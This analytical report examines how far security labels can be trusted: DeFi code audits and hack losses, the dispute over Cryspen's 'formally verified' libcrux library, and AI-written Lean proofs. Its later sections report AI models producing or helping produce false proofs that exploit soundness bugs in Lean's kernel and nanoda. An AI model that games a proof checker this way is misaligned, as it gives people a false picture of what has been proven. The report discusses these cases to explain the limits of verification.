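Bounties may well work, since they continue after launch and pay only for results. Landsman and colleagues describe the effect of top-tier audits on the size of losses as significant, but the standard error in their table is nearly as large as the estimate, so the evidence that these audits reduce losses is weaker than they suggest.

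The two studies could disagree for several reasons. Zhou and colleagues counted audits from any time up to June 2022, while Landsman and colleagues counted only audits before launch. The earlier study covered two blockchains during the first DeFi boom, when skipping an audit may have been a sign of a careless or dishonest team. By 2025, over a hundred firms of very mixed quality were doing audits, so an audit may have been less informative to depositors. Only the later study adjusted for size and complexity. The published figures don't show which of these differences matters most.

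### Losses that a code audit does not examine

Both studies count every kind of hack, including thefts that no code review could have prevented. This makes any benefit from audits look smaller than it is. Beyer's data give a rough idea of how much smaller.

Beyer, who works at the audit firm Oak Security, compared 23,818 published findings from 22 audit firms with the 218 hacks, which cost $7.76 billion in total. Stolen private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet, caused 24.4% of the losses, and phishing and other deception caused 19.5%, for a total of 43.9%. The abstract gives 49.6% for these causes, but in the body of the paper that figure also includes attacks on software suppliers and on voting systems.

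The true share for keys and deception could be higher. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin Network in 2022 as a theft of keys but cannot have counted it as one, since the total for human-related attacks that year is only $502 million. Counting it would raise the share to about 52%, so "about half" is a fair summary either way.

One theft strongly affects these totals. In February 2025 attackers tricked staff at the exchange Bybit into approving a disguised change to the company's wallet contract and took about $1.43 billion. Beyer counts Bybit as an audited project because the wallet contract had been audited, although the screen where staff approved the change had not. This theft makes up a third of the $4.3 billion that audited projects lost. Audited projects account for 55% of all losses with Bybit included and 45% without it.

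Counting Bybit as audited is defensible when measuring what happened to projects that could display the label. But its loss is almost irrelevant as evidence about the quality of code reviews, because the contract executed a transaction its authorised signers had approved.

Beyer classifies nine of the twelve largest losses at audited projects as outside the scope of the audits. The paper's table supports eight at most. The ninth is an $80 million theft from FEI/Rari through reentrancy, in which an attacker calls back into a contract before it has updated its records. Auditors routinely look for this flaw, and it has its own category in Beyer's list of audit findings. As a researcher at an audit firm, Beyer has an interest in placing losses outside the scope of audits, so the classification is worth checking case by case.

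Logic errors, code quality and input checks make up 37.6% of what auditors report but only 3.8% of the money lost. This gap could appear because audits work, since flaws that developers fix before launch don't lead to losses, or because auditors spend their time on harmless problems. Beyer also warns that the two datasets describe different populations.

Feng and colleagues looked more directly at what auditors had missed. In 43 attacks on audited projects, the audit report had mentioned the exploited weakness in 7 cases, of which the developers had left 3 unaddressed and fixed 1 only in part. In another 11, the auditors had looked for that type of weakness and not found it. In the remaining 25, the report did not mention it at all. Limited scope, or at least limited reporting, therefore explains more of these failures than poor detection, which still explains a good number.

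More recently, in 2026, thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by staked ether. They used a weakness outside the contract code, so even a perfect audit of the contracts would not have covered it. The theft is not in Beyer's data, which show only $130 million in losses for that year up to 27 March.

### How markets and users respond to audits

The best evidence of what people believe when they read "audited" comes from token prices, since none of the findings above measure belief. Landsman and colleagues cite earlier research in which token prices rose when projects announced an audit, and audited protocols attracted more deposits.

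The price evidence covers 303 audit releases up to mid-2023. The tokens gained 2.8% to 4.6% on average, depending on whether the gain was measured over one, three or five days. After subtracting Bitcoin's price movement, the gain was 2.2% to 3.4%, and the three-day gain was no longer statistically significant. Price data existed for only a small fraction of the more than 8,500 reports in the full collection, mostly for larger projects.

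About 4% of protocols suffer a hack in their first six months. If a token had that chance of becoming worthless through a hack, removing the risk completely would justify a price rise of roughly 4%. Most hacks don't destroy a token's whole value, so the justified rise is probably smaller. To justify the price rise described above, traders who cared only about security would have to believe that an audit removes most of the danger, and the studies above give little support for that.

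But an audit costs money and often comes just before a launch or fundraiser, so traders may also take its release as a sign that the project is serious and nearly ready. A price rise for that reason would not be overconfidence, and the data are not enough to distinguish the two motives.

Traders seem to pay attention to more than the label. Prices rose significantly only when the report referred to industry guidelines for contract security. They did not rise noticeably for projects that had already been attacked, though that group was small. Yet the number of problems listed in the report made no detectable difference. Either traders did not read that far, or they understood that a long list can indicate a thorough review.

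The second reading would be reasonable, because audits vary widely. The firms with the best reputations reported more than nine issues per audit on average, while the others reported less than one. At the firm with the most audits in the collection, prices started at $250, and its reports listed no issues. Prices at OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits started at $5,000. For the median project in the price data, worth $37 million, a gain of 2.8% is about $1 million. If a cheap report produces even part of that gain, a project has a strong incentive to buy one.

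The harm a hack does depends more on deposits than on token prices. Larger deposits can cancel out the benefit of an audit, as in the worked example near the start. If some audits don't lower the risk, every extra dollar they attract adds to the expected loss. The deposit figures don't measure how risky depositors think the protocols are.

Feng and colleagues interviewed users, who regarded audits as necessary but knew little about what auditors do. Some found the reports too technical to follow. Most thought audits were not effective enough, citing uneven quality among firms and too little attention to how a project is meant to work as a business. Users with these doubts may still deposit money because a protocol is labelled as audited, but the interviews did not test this.

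Customers seem to forgive audit firms quickly. Landsman and colleagues found that when a protocol was hacked, its auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, roughly a fifth of an average top-tier firm's share. After six months the loss was no longer statistically detectable. The teams behind hacked protocols tended to switch to a larger auditor, which suggests that they still valued the "audited" label or expected their users to.

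### How audits age

Most audits by hired firms examine the code once, before launch. Later changes can make the report less reliable, even if it was entirely accurate when written. Zhou et al. and Beyer still count a protocol as audited no matter how old its report is.

Developers may change the code, or use it in a new way, as happened with Balancer's rounding function. Beyer names three large thefts, from Nomad, Euler and Qubit, in which the flaw was in the contracts themselves. He attributes them to changes after the audit, parts left out of scope, or paths through the code that the reviewers had not fully explored. Beyer does not say which explanation applies to which theft, so it is unclear how many involved ageing.

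Outdated audits are probably not the main cause of hacks. Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80% of first hacks came within six months of launch, when the audit report was still recent. This figure somewhat exaggerates the danger of the early months, because the hack data end in June 2025, before the newest protocols could have had a late hack. Old protocols can still lose very large sums because they have had years to collect deposits.

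Better tools for finding bugs could make an audit's age more important. An audit from 2021 reflects what a few people could find in a few weeks with the tools of 2021. Landsman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models on smart contracts and concluded that the models could substantially help teams check their own code, and models have become much stronger since then. Developers can use them to re-examine an old contract, but so can thieves, who can usually read the contract's code on the blockchain.

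An old audit can also become unreliable even if the contract hasn't changed, because the mathematics behind the contract may turn out to be weaker than people thought. Many Ethereum contracts use BN254, an elliptic curve (a mathematical structure used in cryptography), to check zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster way to attack curves of this type, which cut BN254's estimated strength from about 128 bits to roughly 100. Each lost bit halves the work an attacker has to do.

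An auditor who reviews such a contract checks that it uses the curve correctly but assumes the curve itself is secure. A formal proof of the contract's code normally rests on the same assumption. If an attacker could break the curve, the contract might accept a forged proof while running exactly as the auditors said it would. Another advance like the one in 2016 would therefore reduce the protection that existing reports offer, even where the auditors made no mistake. A depositor who sees only an "audited" badge can't tell whether the contract depends on BN254.

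## libcrux: bugs in a cryptographic library sold as formally verified

Smart contracts, browsers and messaging apps usually get their cryptography from shared libraries, so a mistake in one library can affect every program that uses it. Cryspen, a small Paris company that specialises in formal verification, writes one such library, libcrux, in the programming language Rust. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux for encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Through Signal, libcrux has roughly 40 million users a day, according to an estimate by bshastry, who tests cryptographic libraries. Bernstein (2026), in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, says Firefox and OpenSSH use it too.

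Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified. In February 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi began publicly reporting bugs in it, including some in its specifications and proofs. Cryspen has fixed many of them, so the argument is more about what the label covered and whether any of the bugs were in "verified code" than about whether they exist.

### How Cryspen verifies the code

Many of libcrux's algorithms come from HACL\*, the older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Cryspen converts that code to Rust and adds hand-written functions around it, which it has not verified. For two newer algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, its developers write the Rust themselves. (ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are US standards designed to resist quantum computers.)

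A tool called hax translates this Rust into F\*, a language for programs and proofs, and F\* checks the translation against a specification. The proofs in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) were meant to show that the code computes the right answers and never "panics", or stops abruptly on an error.

Developers can also tell F\* to admit a module, which makes F\* accept the claims about that module without checking them. This is useful while a proof is unfinished or when checking is slow. But until somebody runs the check, an admitted module is no more proven than ordinary code.

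### The label and the small print

Rust Digger's *libcrux* (2023), a package listing, carries Cryspen's description of libcrux as "a formally verified cryptographic library". Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4*, the page for a later version, still has the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". Below it, Cryspen describes the library more carefully, as a pre-release that includes verified code, and asks anyone who wants to use it in production to contact the company first. By April 2026, Cryspen claimed on its product page, *libcrux*, only that verification eliminates certain bugs from "large sections of its codebase".

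Other statements went further. In a claim quoted by Bernstein, Cryspen described its post-quantum implementations as "panic free, functionally correct, and secret independent", without mentioning any parts that lack a proof. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's employer, the consultancy Symbolic Software, quotes Cryspen as offering "the highest level of assurance". The post also twice puts "free of bugs" in quotation marks, as if Cryspen had said it. That looks like a misquotation, because the post first uses the words without quotation marks, as its own reading of the advertising.

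There is little evidence of how developers understood these claims. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* asserts that many people take "formally verified" to mean that a computer has confirmed every detail, but it cites no survey. bshastry, at least, understood the label well. He expected the proofs to reduce errors in the mathematical core, but tested the library anyway. Signal uses libcrux, but that doesn't show whether it relied on the tagline or discussed the limits with Cryspen.

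### A bug outside the proofs: byte order in Signal

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related Cryspen library that encrypts messages to a public key. In the latest revision, from June 2026, Kobeissi places nine in unverified code and four in "formally verified specification and proof code".

One of the nine disrupted Signal. libcrux has several versions of the same routines, called backends, each tuned to a different type of processor. Numbers in ML-KEM can be too big for a single byte, so the backends must store the bytes in the same order. For example, 3,328 is 13 × 256 + 0, so a program can store it as the bytes 13 and 0. A program that reads those bytes in the opposite order gets 0 × 256 + 13, which is 13.

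libcrux's backends did not agree. The mismatch affected an "incremental" interface to ML-KEM, which splits keys and ciphertexts into pieces, and Signal had built its post-quantum ratchet on that interface, as a copy of the code, Signal's *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, shows. The ratchet is the part of the app that keeps replacing a conversation's keys. PQShield's *Diving into Signal’s New Post-Quantum Protocol* describes how Signal combines it with an older ratchet to add protection against quantum computers. Users on several operating systems had messages that failed to decrypt until a fix arrived, according to Red Sky Alliance.

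Proofs about the arithmetic in each backend could be correct while the bytes got reversed between them. Testing on one type of machine could also miss the problem, because a program that reverses the bytes when writing and again when reading gets the right number back.

Filippo Valsorda reported another processor-dependent bug in November 2025. Some ARM chips lack an instruction that libcrux uses to compute SHA-3, a standard hash function. On those chips, an unverified substitute for the instruction passed the wrong arguments, which led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025). Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, said that he introduced the bug and that the machines he tested on never ran the faulty code.

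### A bug in the specification: the decompression constant

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses some of them to a few bits before sending them. To decompress a number from *d* bits, the receiver multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before they divide, then dropping the remainder, so the correct amount to add here is half of 2^*d*.

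Cryspen's F\* specification added 1,664 instead. That is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and somebody had evidently used it for both functions. With four bits the divisor is 16, so the specification should have added 8:

| Compressed value | Correct result | Result under the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 8) ÷ 16, or 0 | (0 + 1,664) ÷ 16, or 104 |
| 1 | (3,329 + 8) ÷ 16, or 208 | (3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 16, or 312 |

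The error is worse for one-bit values, which ML-KEM uses to encode each bit of the secret. A 0 should decompress to 0 and a 1 to 1,665, which are as far apart as possible when numbers wrap around at 3,329. Under the specification, the two bits decompress to 832 and 2,496 instead. Both numbers are almost exactly halfway between the correct values, so once encryption adds random noise, a receiver could not reliably tell which bit the sender meant.

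Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is Kobeissi's later name for Cryspen) claims that the specification is wrong for every input at all five compression sizes. The claim is true for four sizes. At the fifth, eleven bits, the two constants give different answers for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and zero decompresses correctly.

The error did not harm users, because the Rust code that Cryspen ships has the right constant. The code and its specification differed for eighteen months without anyone noticing. The build instructions made F\* accept without proof the module that links them, so nobody compared the two. Yet Cryspen marked this module "yes" for correctness in its public status file, which lists what it has proved about each module.

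An attempt to prove that the correct code matched the incorrect specification should have failed, and the failure would have led the developers to the wrong constant. Symbolic Software argues that finished proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against a wrong definition, but that can't be right for this bug. The more serious fault was the unchecked proof that Cryspen listed as complete.

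Two of the other three errors in specifications and proofs went undetected for the same reason. The ML-KEM specification lacked a step of encryption that converts polynomials back from a form used for fast multiplication. A lemma (a small supporting proof) contained the false statement that 12-bit values, which run from 0 to 4,095, all fit in a single bit. F\* would have rejected the lemma, but the build skipped "slow" modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned the check on.

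The fourth error, reported in Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), was that a specification for one of the processor's multiplication instructions computed *x* × *x* instead of *x* × *y*. Even a full check would have missed it, because F\* accepted the statements about this function as axioms. The shipped program was again unaffected, because it uses the processor's real instruction.

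### Were there bugs in the verified code?

Bhargavan replied for Cryspen on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first post. He wrote that not all of libcrux is verified and that the guarantees apply only to the verified modules. Users also have to trust the Rust compiler, hax and F\*. Cryspen tests on only a few common platforms and does not prove that the compiled program is free of timing leaks. It documents what it has proved about each part of the library. According to Bhargavan, nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

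This is a fair account of what formal verification can do, and the warnings about the pre-release status support it. Bhargavan also said that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to make these details clearer, which is close to admitting that the old wording was not clear enough.

The claim about module documentation is weaker. The build admitted at least two modules that the status file listed as fully verified. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the repository "must reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips modules by default. The error in the status file is the most damaging of Kobeissi's findings about the label, because a developer who distrusted the tagline and looked up the details would still have concluded that those modules were fully verified.

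Whether the verified code had bugs depends on what counts as code. None of the four errors changed what the program computes, so they contradict Bhargavan only if code includes specifications and proofs. Cryspen could answer that an admitted module is not verified and so does not count, but then its status file was wrong.

RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reports a later, high-severity bug in how libcrux checks ML-DSA signatures on Intel-type processors. Cryspen lists several modules for those processors as verified. If the bug was in one of them, it would be a bug in verified code in Bhargavan's own sense of the term.

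Kobeissi's side also overstates its case. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* claims that Cryspen's build "defaults to admitting everything", but Symbolic Software's own earlier post counted 27 ML-DSA modules that F\* does check. Those modules cover arithmetic and encoding, while the build admits the top-level code for signing, verifying and generating keys. "Verification theatre" fairly describes the false entries in the status file, but not libcrux as a whole.

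### How dangerous were the bugs?

Only the two processor-dependent bugs are known to have produced wrong results on real machines, and both were in unverified code. Of the other bugs, the most serious in theory was in hpke-rs, which numbers the messages in each encrypted session. It must never reuse a number, because a repeat can let an attacker read messages and forge new ones. But it stored the count in 32 bits, so the count returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages.

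flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that openly takes Kobeissi's side, argues that a big server could reach this limit within ten seconds, since Google's servers handle hundreds of millions of encrypted tokens a second. But each session has its own counter, and the post doesn't show that all those tokens belong to one session. An application that sent a thousand messages a second in a single session would need about fifty days.

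Two other bugs affected how libcrux checks ML-DSA signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, one check should reject values of 130,994 or more, but a doubled constant raised the limit in libcrux to 262,066. The signature format cannot represent anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. The library also left out a limit on part of the signature, and Symbolic Software says this could help a forger.

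Bernstein doesn't count either bug as severe, because neither has been shown to let an attacker quickly forge a signature on a new message. When Bernstein last checked, Firefox and OpenSSH had not yet started using ML-DSA. Bernstein's paper still doesn't endorse the label, and it puts "verified" in quotation marks when describing the library.

The number of bugs is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reported five more bugs, bringing its count to sixteen. Four of the five were in code for secure web connections. One of these made a Cryspen component reject about 75% of valid signatures of a very common type. Failed connections on that scale would be hard to miss in regular use, so the component probably had few users.

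### Five types of gap, and Amazon's approach

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarises. Each has a bug that fits it:

| Where the gap is | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code differs from the model in the proofs | Wrong SHA-3 results on some ARM chips |
| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs accepts a key exchange whose secret is all zeros |
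| The specification omits a rule that some applications need | An outsider can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one |
| Code that joins verified parts together has a mistake | libcrux fixes certain bits of an Ed25519 key before hashing as well as after, when it should do so only after |
| The specification or proof is wrong | The decompression constant |

Some of the examples are mild. The Ed25519 mistake reduced the number of possible keys from 2^256 to 2^251, still far too many to search. Bernstein points out that ECDSA itself allows the second signature, so programmers don't generally regard it as a vulnerability. The second signature does matter to systems such as Bitcoin that require each signature to have a single form.

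Kobeissi found the same five types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, so they are not unique to Cryspen. Amazon handled them differently. It describes its proofs as covering portions of its libraries, runs the proofs automatically on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platform.

Slides from Amazon Web Services (2024) give an example of such a description. The entry for one key-exchange algorithm lists the processor family (Intel's Sandy Bridge or later), the three proof tools and the time the check takes, 423 seconds. Someone running the library on an ARM chip can see that this proof does not apply. The slides were for specialists, so it is fairer to compare them with Cryspen's status file than with its tagline. The status file was just as detailed, but it could stop matching what the build checked, which is less likely with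 a record tied to automatic checks.

According to an often-quoted figure, only 58.4% of Cryspen's deployed ML-KEM code has its proofs checked. The figure comes from flyingpenguin, who gives it while discussing Kobeissi's paper but doesn't explain whether it is a share of lines, functions or modules. It does not appear in the paper's abstract. The claim that coverage is incomplete is well supported, since the build did admit important ML-KEM modules without checking their proofs, but the exact number is best treated as unconfirmed. It would also be a poor guide to risk, because even a small unverified part can contain most of the bugs, as in HACL\*.

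### The quarrel over disclosure

Both sides have a commercial interest. Cryspen offers paid support for libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026) sells cryptographic audits, including formal verification, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's post on Cryspen's TLS code ends by inviting readers to hire the firm.

In early February, Symbolic Software submitted four fixes through public pull requests on Cryspen's code repository, where attackers could read about the flaws before users had updated. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed the requests, called the disclosures "irresponsible", blocked Symbolic Software's account and then copied its fixes without credit. But a security notice dated 12 February (Cryspen, 2026) names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems, and Symbolic Software notes that the ML-DSA fixes in March credited him.

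Cryspen handled its public warnings poorly. Developers' tools search the RustSec database for known flaws in Rust packages, so a bug that isn't listed there is easy to miss. An outside developer had to file the entry for the ARM bug in 2025. Bhargavan later told The Register, as quoted by flyingpenguin, that "we did not do great with these advisories". In late March Cryspen filed entries with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

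Valsorda, who found the ARM bug, nevertheless thought Cryspen's behaviour "unobjectionable" and doubted that Kobeissi had acted in good faith, according to Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*. The dispute doesn't affect the technical findings, most of which anyone can check against the published standards.

### Can developers trust the translation?

In April, Kobeissi (2026) examined hax, the tool behind libcrux's proofs, in *Verification Facade*. hax translates Rust into F\*, and Kobeissi argues that a proof about the translation may not hold for the Rust program that runs. The translation takes 35 steps, which nobody has verified. Kobeissi identifies three classes of gap: the translation can change what a program means, F\* may lack a specification of what a basic operation does, and programmers can insert claims that F\* accepts without proof.

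One of the paper's five demonstrations uses the last of these. A program that generates Ed25519 keys is supposed to clear a certain bit. Kobeissi's version sets the bit instead, then tells F\* to assume it is clear. The contradiction lets F\* prove anything about the rest of the function, as with the students' contradictory sorting specifications. The program still passes the usual test of signing a message and verifying the signature.

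Another demonstration uses the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates groups of bits by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. hax's F\* library has no definition of rotation, so F\* would also accept a version that rotates by 15, 11, 7 and 6. Standard test vectors, which are inputs with known outputs, would catch that mistake, and Cryspen runs them.

Kobeissi wrote all five programs for the paper, so they show what hax could let through rather than bugs in libcrux. F\* fully accepted only three of them. The other two failed for what Symbolic Software describes as an unrelated technical reason. They still met the paper's criteria, which require hax to translate a program without warnings but do not require F\* to accept the proof. A failed proof creates false confidence only if the developers then admit the module, which Symbolic Software says projects using hax do with the type of loop in question.

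The post on the paper concedes that hax "verifies what it claims to verify" for simple functions with bounded loops and precise specifications. Bhargavan's February reply had already listed hax among the things users must trust, so the paper shows how a disclosed assumption could fail. Symbolic Software told hax's maintainers about the loop problem before publication and says the fix is one line.

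### Evidence that verification works

Two sets of tests found no errors in libcrux's ML-KEM code. Version 0.0.8 passed 54 of 78 tests by Symbolic Software (2026) and failed none. Those tests were based partly on mistakes found in real audits. bshastry compared libcrux with other implementations in about 10 million runs and found no disagreement. Neither result rules out a rare error, but code that followed the faulty decompression rule would have failed quickly.

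Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, provide stronger evidence. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested a range of C compilers on randomly generated programs, and every compiler sometimes produced wrong machine code. CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, did so only because of errors in its unverified parts. After its developers fixed those errors, tests using about six years of processor time found no more. That result depends on proofs that CompCert's developers had completed and checked, so it is not evidence for the correctness of the libcrux modules that Cryspen's build admitted.

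## AI-written proofs and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: what the checker covers

Errors in libcrux's specifications went unnoticed largely because nobody ran the proof checker on the modules concerned. What a machine has checked matters even more now that language models write proofs too long for anyone to read. Many of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Amazon sells a service that applies formal logic to chatbot answers and advertises it as up to 99% accurate.

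### How Lean checks a proof

To prove something in Lean, an author writes the theorem as a precise statement and then a proof, often as a series of commands that set off an automated search. Lean expands these commands into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows the fixed rules of Lean's logic. If the author or the search software has made a mistake in a step, the kernel rejects the chain. Readers therefore don't have to follow the proof or trust its author, who may be a language model or even someone dishonest.

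They still have to read the theorem, because "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements", as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a result from quantum complexity theory into Lean, and lists several ways a statement can go wrong. A theorem can assume its own conclusion, or the definition of an object can contain an unproved step. A claim that something exists can be true only of a degenerate example, much like the sorting routine that returned an empty list.

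Lean has a placeholder for unfinished proofs, similar to the admitted modules in libcrux. But one command lists every assumption behind a theorem, including any placeholder. In April 2026 the quantum project's developers discovered that one of its theorems rested on a placeholder, and then made the build fail whenever an unexpected assumption appeared. *Keel* (2026) presents an AI-assisted, Lean-checked component for the Linux kernel and reports its assumptions. The theorems about the component need only Lean's three standard axioms, and the link to a mathematical model of the C language needs two more.

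In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 175,187 Lean files, with no accompanying paper. A critic named Nielsen traced part of the proof and found a condition that was meant to express a geometric fact but would be satisfied by anything. Nielsen concluded that the whole proof was an empty tautology.

Schiller (2026) compiled the archive in 52 hours and confirmed that it contains the trivial condition (*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*). The condition adds nothing to the theorem but doesn't weaken it, just as a proof that 5 = 2 + 3 is still correct if it includes a remark that 2 = 2.

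Schiller also checked the parts that readers do need to check. The final statement is the standard one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics: every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4 and so on. The proof uses the three standard axioms and no placeholders, and Schiller cites reports that independent checkers have accepted it too. Nielsen's mistake was the opposite of overconfidence, giving a sound proof too little credit because of a step that readers can ignore.

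Software is harder because it seldom has a standard, accepted statement of what to prove. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The researchers wrote the proof largely with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and didn't inspect it, because a proof assistant called Rocq checks it. But they were heavily involved in designing the specifications, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as the paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor. Even so, they claim to have proved only their exact theorem, not that xv6 is "correct or bug-free".

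### lean-zip: a proof and a headline

Ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Lean (2026) described this work less carefully in slides from June 2026, crediting a general-purpose AI with having "proved the code correct".

The main theorem is that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any setting, and then decompress it, you get the original data back. The June version replaces the fixed limit with a maximum size the user chooses.

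This theorem is a strong guarantee against corrupted data, but a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller or follows the zlib format, though other proofs cover parts of the format and lean-zip passed a test suite. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip didn't create, such as a malicious file made by an attacker.

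A blogger tested lean-zip against such files in April 2026 and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent wouldn't give up on code it knew was verified, then asked the agent to find flaws. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found two other problems.

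One was a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. A tiny file could list its contents as several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. The agents had never proved anything about this part. The other was an overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requests. If the request is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the program writes far more data than the reserved space can hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

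The test is weak evidence for the blogger's claim that verification explains why the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Like many modern languages, Lean prevents ordinary code from writing outside its memory, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about that code. The fuzzers also found no memory errors originating in the archive code, which had no theorems. The AI agent, which had not been told that the code was verified, credited Lean's type system.

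In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), the commenter ctmnt objected to the blog post's title, saying that the blogger had found no errors in the proven code and had admitted this at the end of the post. The complaint is fair, since someone who saw only the title would probably think a proof had turned out to be wrong, and might then trust verified software too little.

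But "this program" is also a natural name for the whole of lean-zip. Knowing that a crash was in an unverified part doesn't help a user whose program crashes on a malicious archive. The title is misleading because it accepts an overly broad claim, which Lean was still making two months after the test. The post is also careless about the verification boundary. It first describes the code under test as "purely the verified code" and later explains that the archive part had no theorems.

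### False proofs that Lean accepted

The overflow could crash a Lean program, but it did not make a theorem false. A soundness bug, which lets a proof checker accept a false statement, is more serious for anyone who relies on proofs. People reported several in Lean's kernel in July and August 2026, and AI models helped find or exploit many of them.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's (2026) release notes of 22 July. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where there were already simpler ways to cheat.

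Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which was an open problem at the time. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it with no suspicious assumptions. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar had produced it with AI assistance and used it to promote a company built on Candle, a rival checker he co-wrote.

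On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the trick to a missing check in how the kernel handled certain data type definitions. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report, and the notes by Lean (2026) date the corrected release to the same day. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that the fault was in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because another part of Lean would reject the faulty definition before it reached the kernel.

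The developers then examined the surrounding code. Lean's 10 August notes (Lean, 2026) list five confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof, along with several precautionary changes. OpenAI's internal models produced false proofs that relied on two more bugs, which the developers fixed on 21 August (Lean, 2026).

September's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a different kind of trick. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic had recently announced a 13-million-line Lean version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a fake proof short enough to fit in a screenshot and explains that it did not exploit a soundness bug in the kernel.

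Lean lets authors skip a slow calculation in the kernel and accept the answer from compiled code instead. Trail of Bits found a text operation for which the compiled code and Lean's logic gave contradictory answers, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. This shortcut adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean's list of assumptions shows it as an extra axiom, so a reader who checked the list would have been warned. The developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

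No genuine result is known to have been affected by these bugs. Lean's release notes and the developers' account don't mention any, and an honest author would be unlikely to trigger a bug by accident. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses Lean 4.33.1, which includes the July and August fixes. That version still had the flaw behind the Fermat trick, but Schiller searched the proof's source files and found no use of the compiled-code shortcut.

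In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their old proofs with a corrected kernel. This is much easier than repeating an audit. Checking all of Mathlib takes about 34 minutes, according to Lean's public test site for proof checkers. The corrected kernel accepts both Mathlib and a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow.

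### What a second checker adds

For important proofs, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which builds a submitted proof in a sandbox so that the author's code can't interfere with the check. According to Lean's package index, comparator can also run nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. But two of the five bugs in the August list could fool comparator when used without an outside checker such as nanoda.

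The Collatz disproof also passed nanoda, so for a few days it could truthfully have been labeled "accepted by two independent checkers". It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developer had fixed the nanoda bug a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

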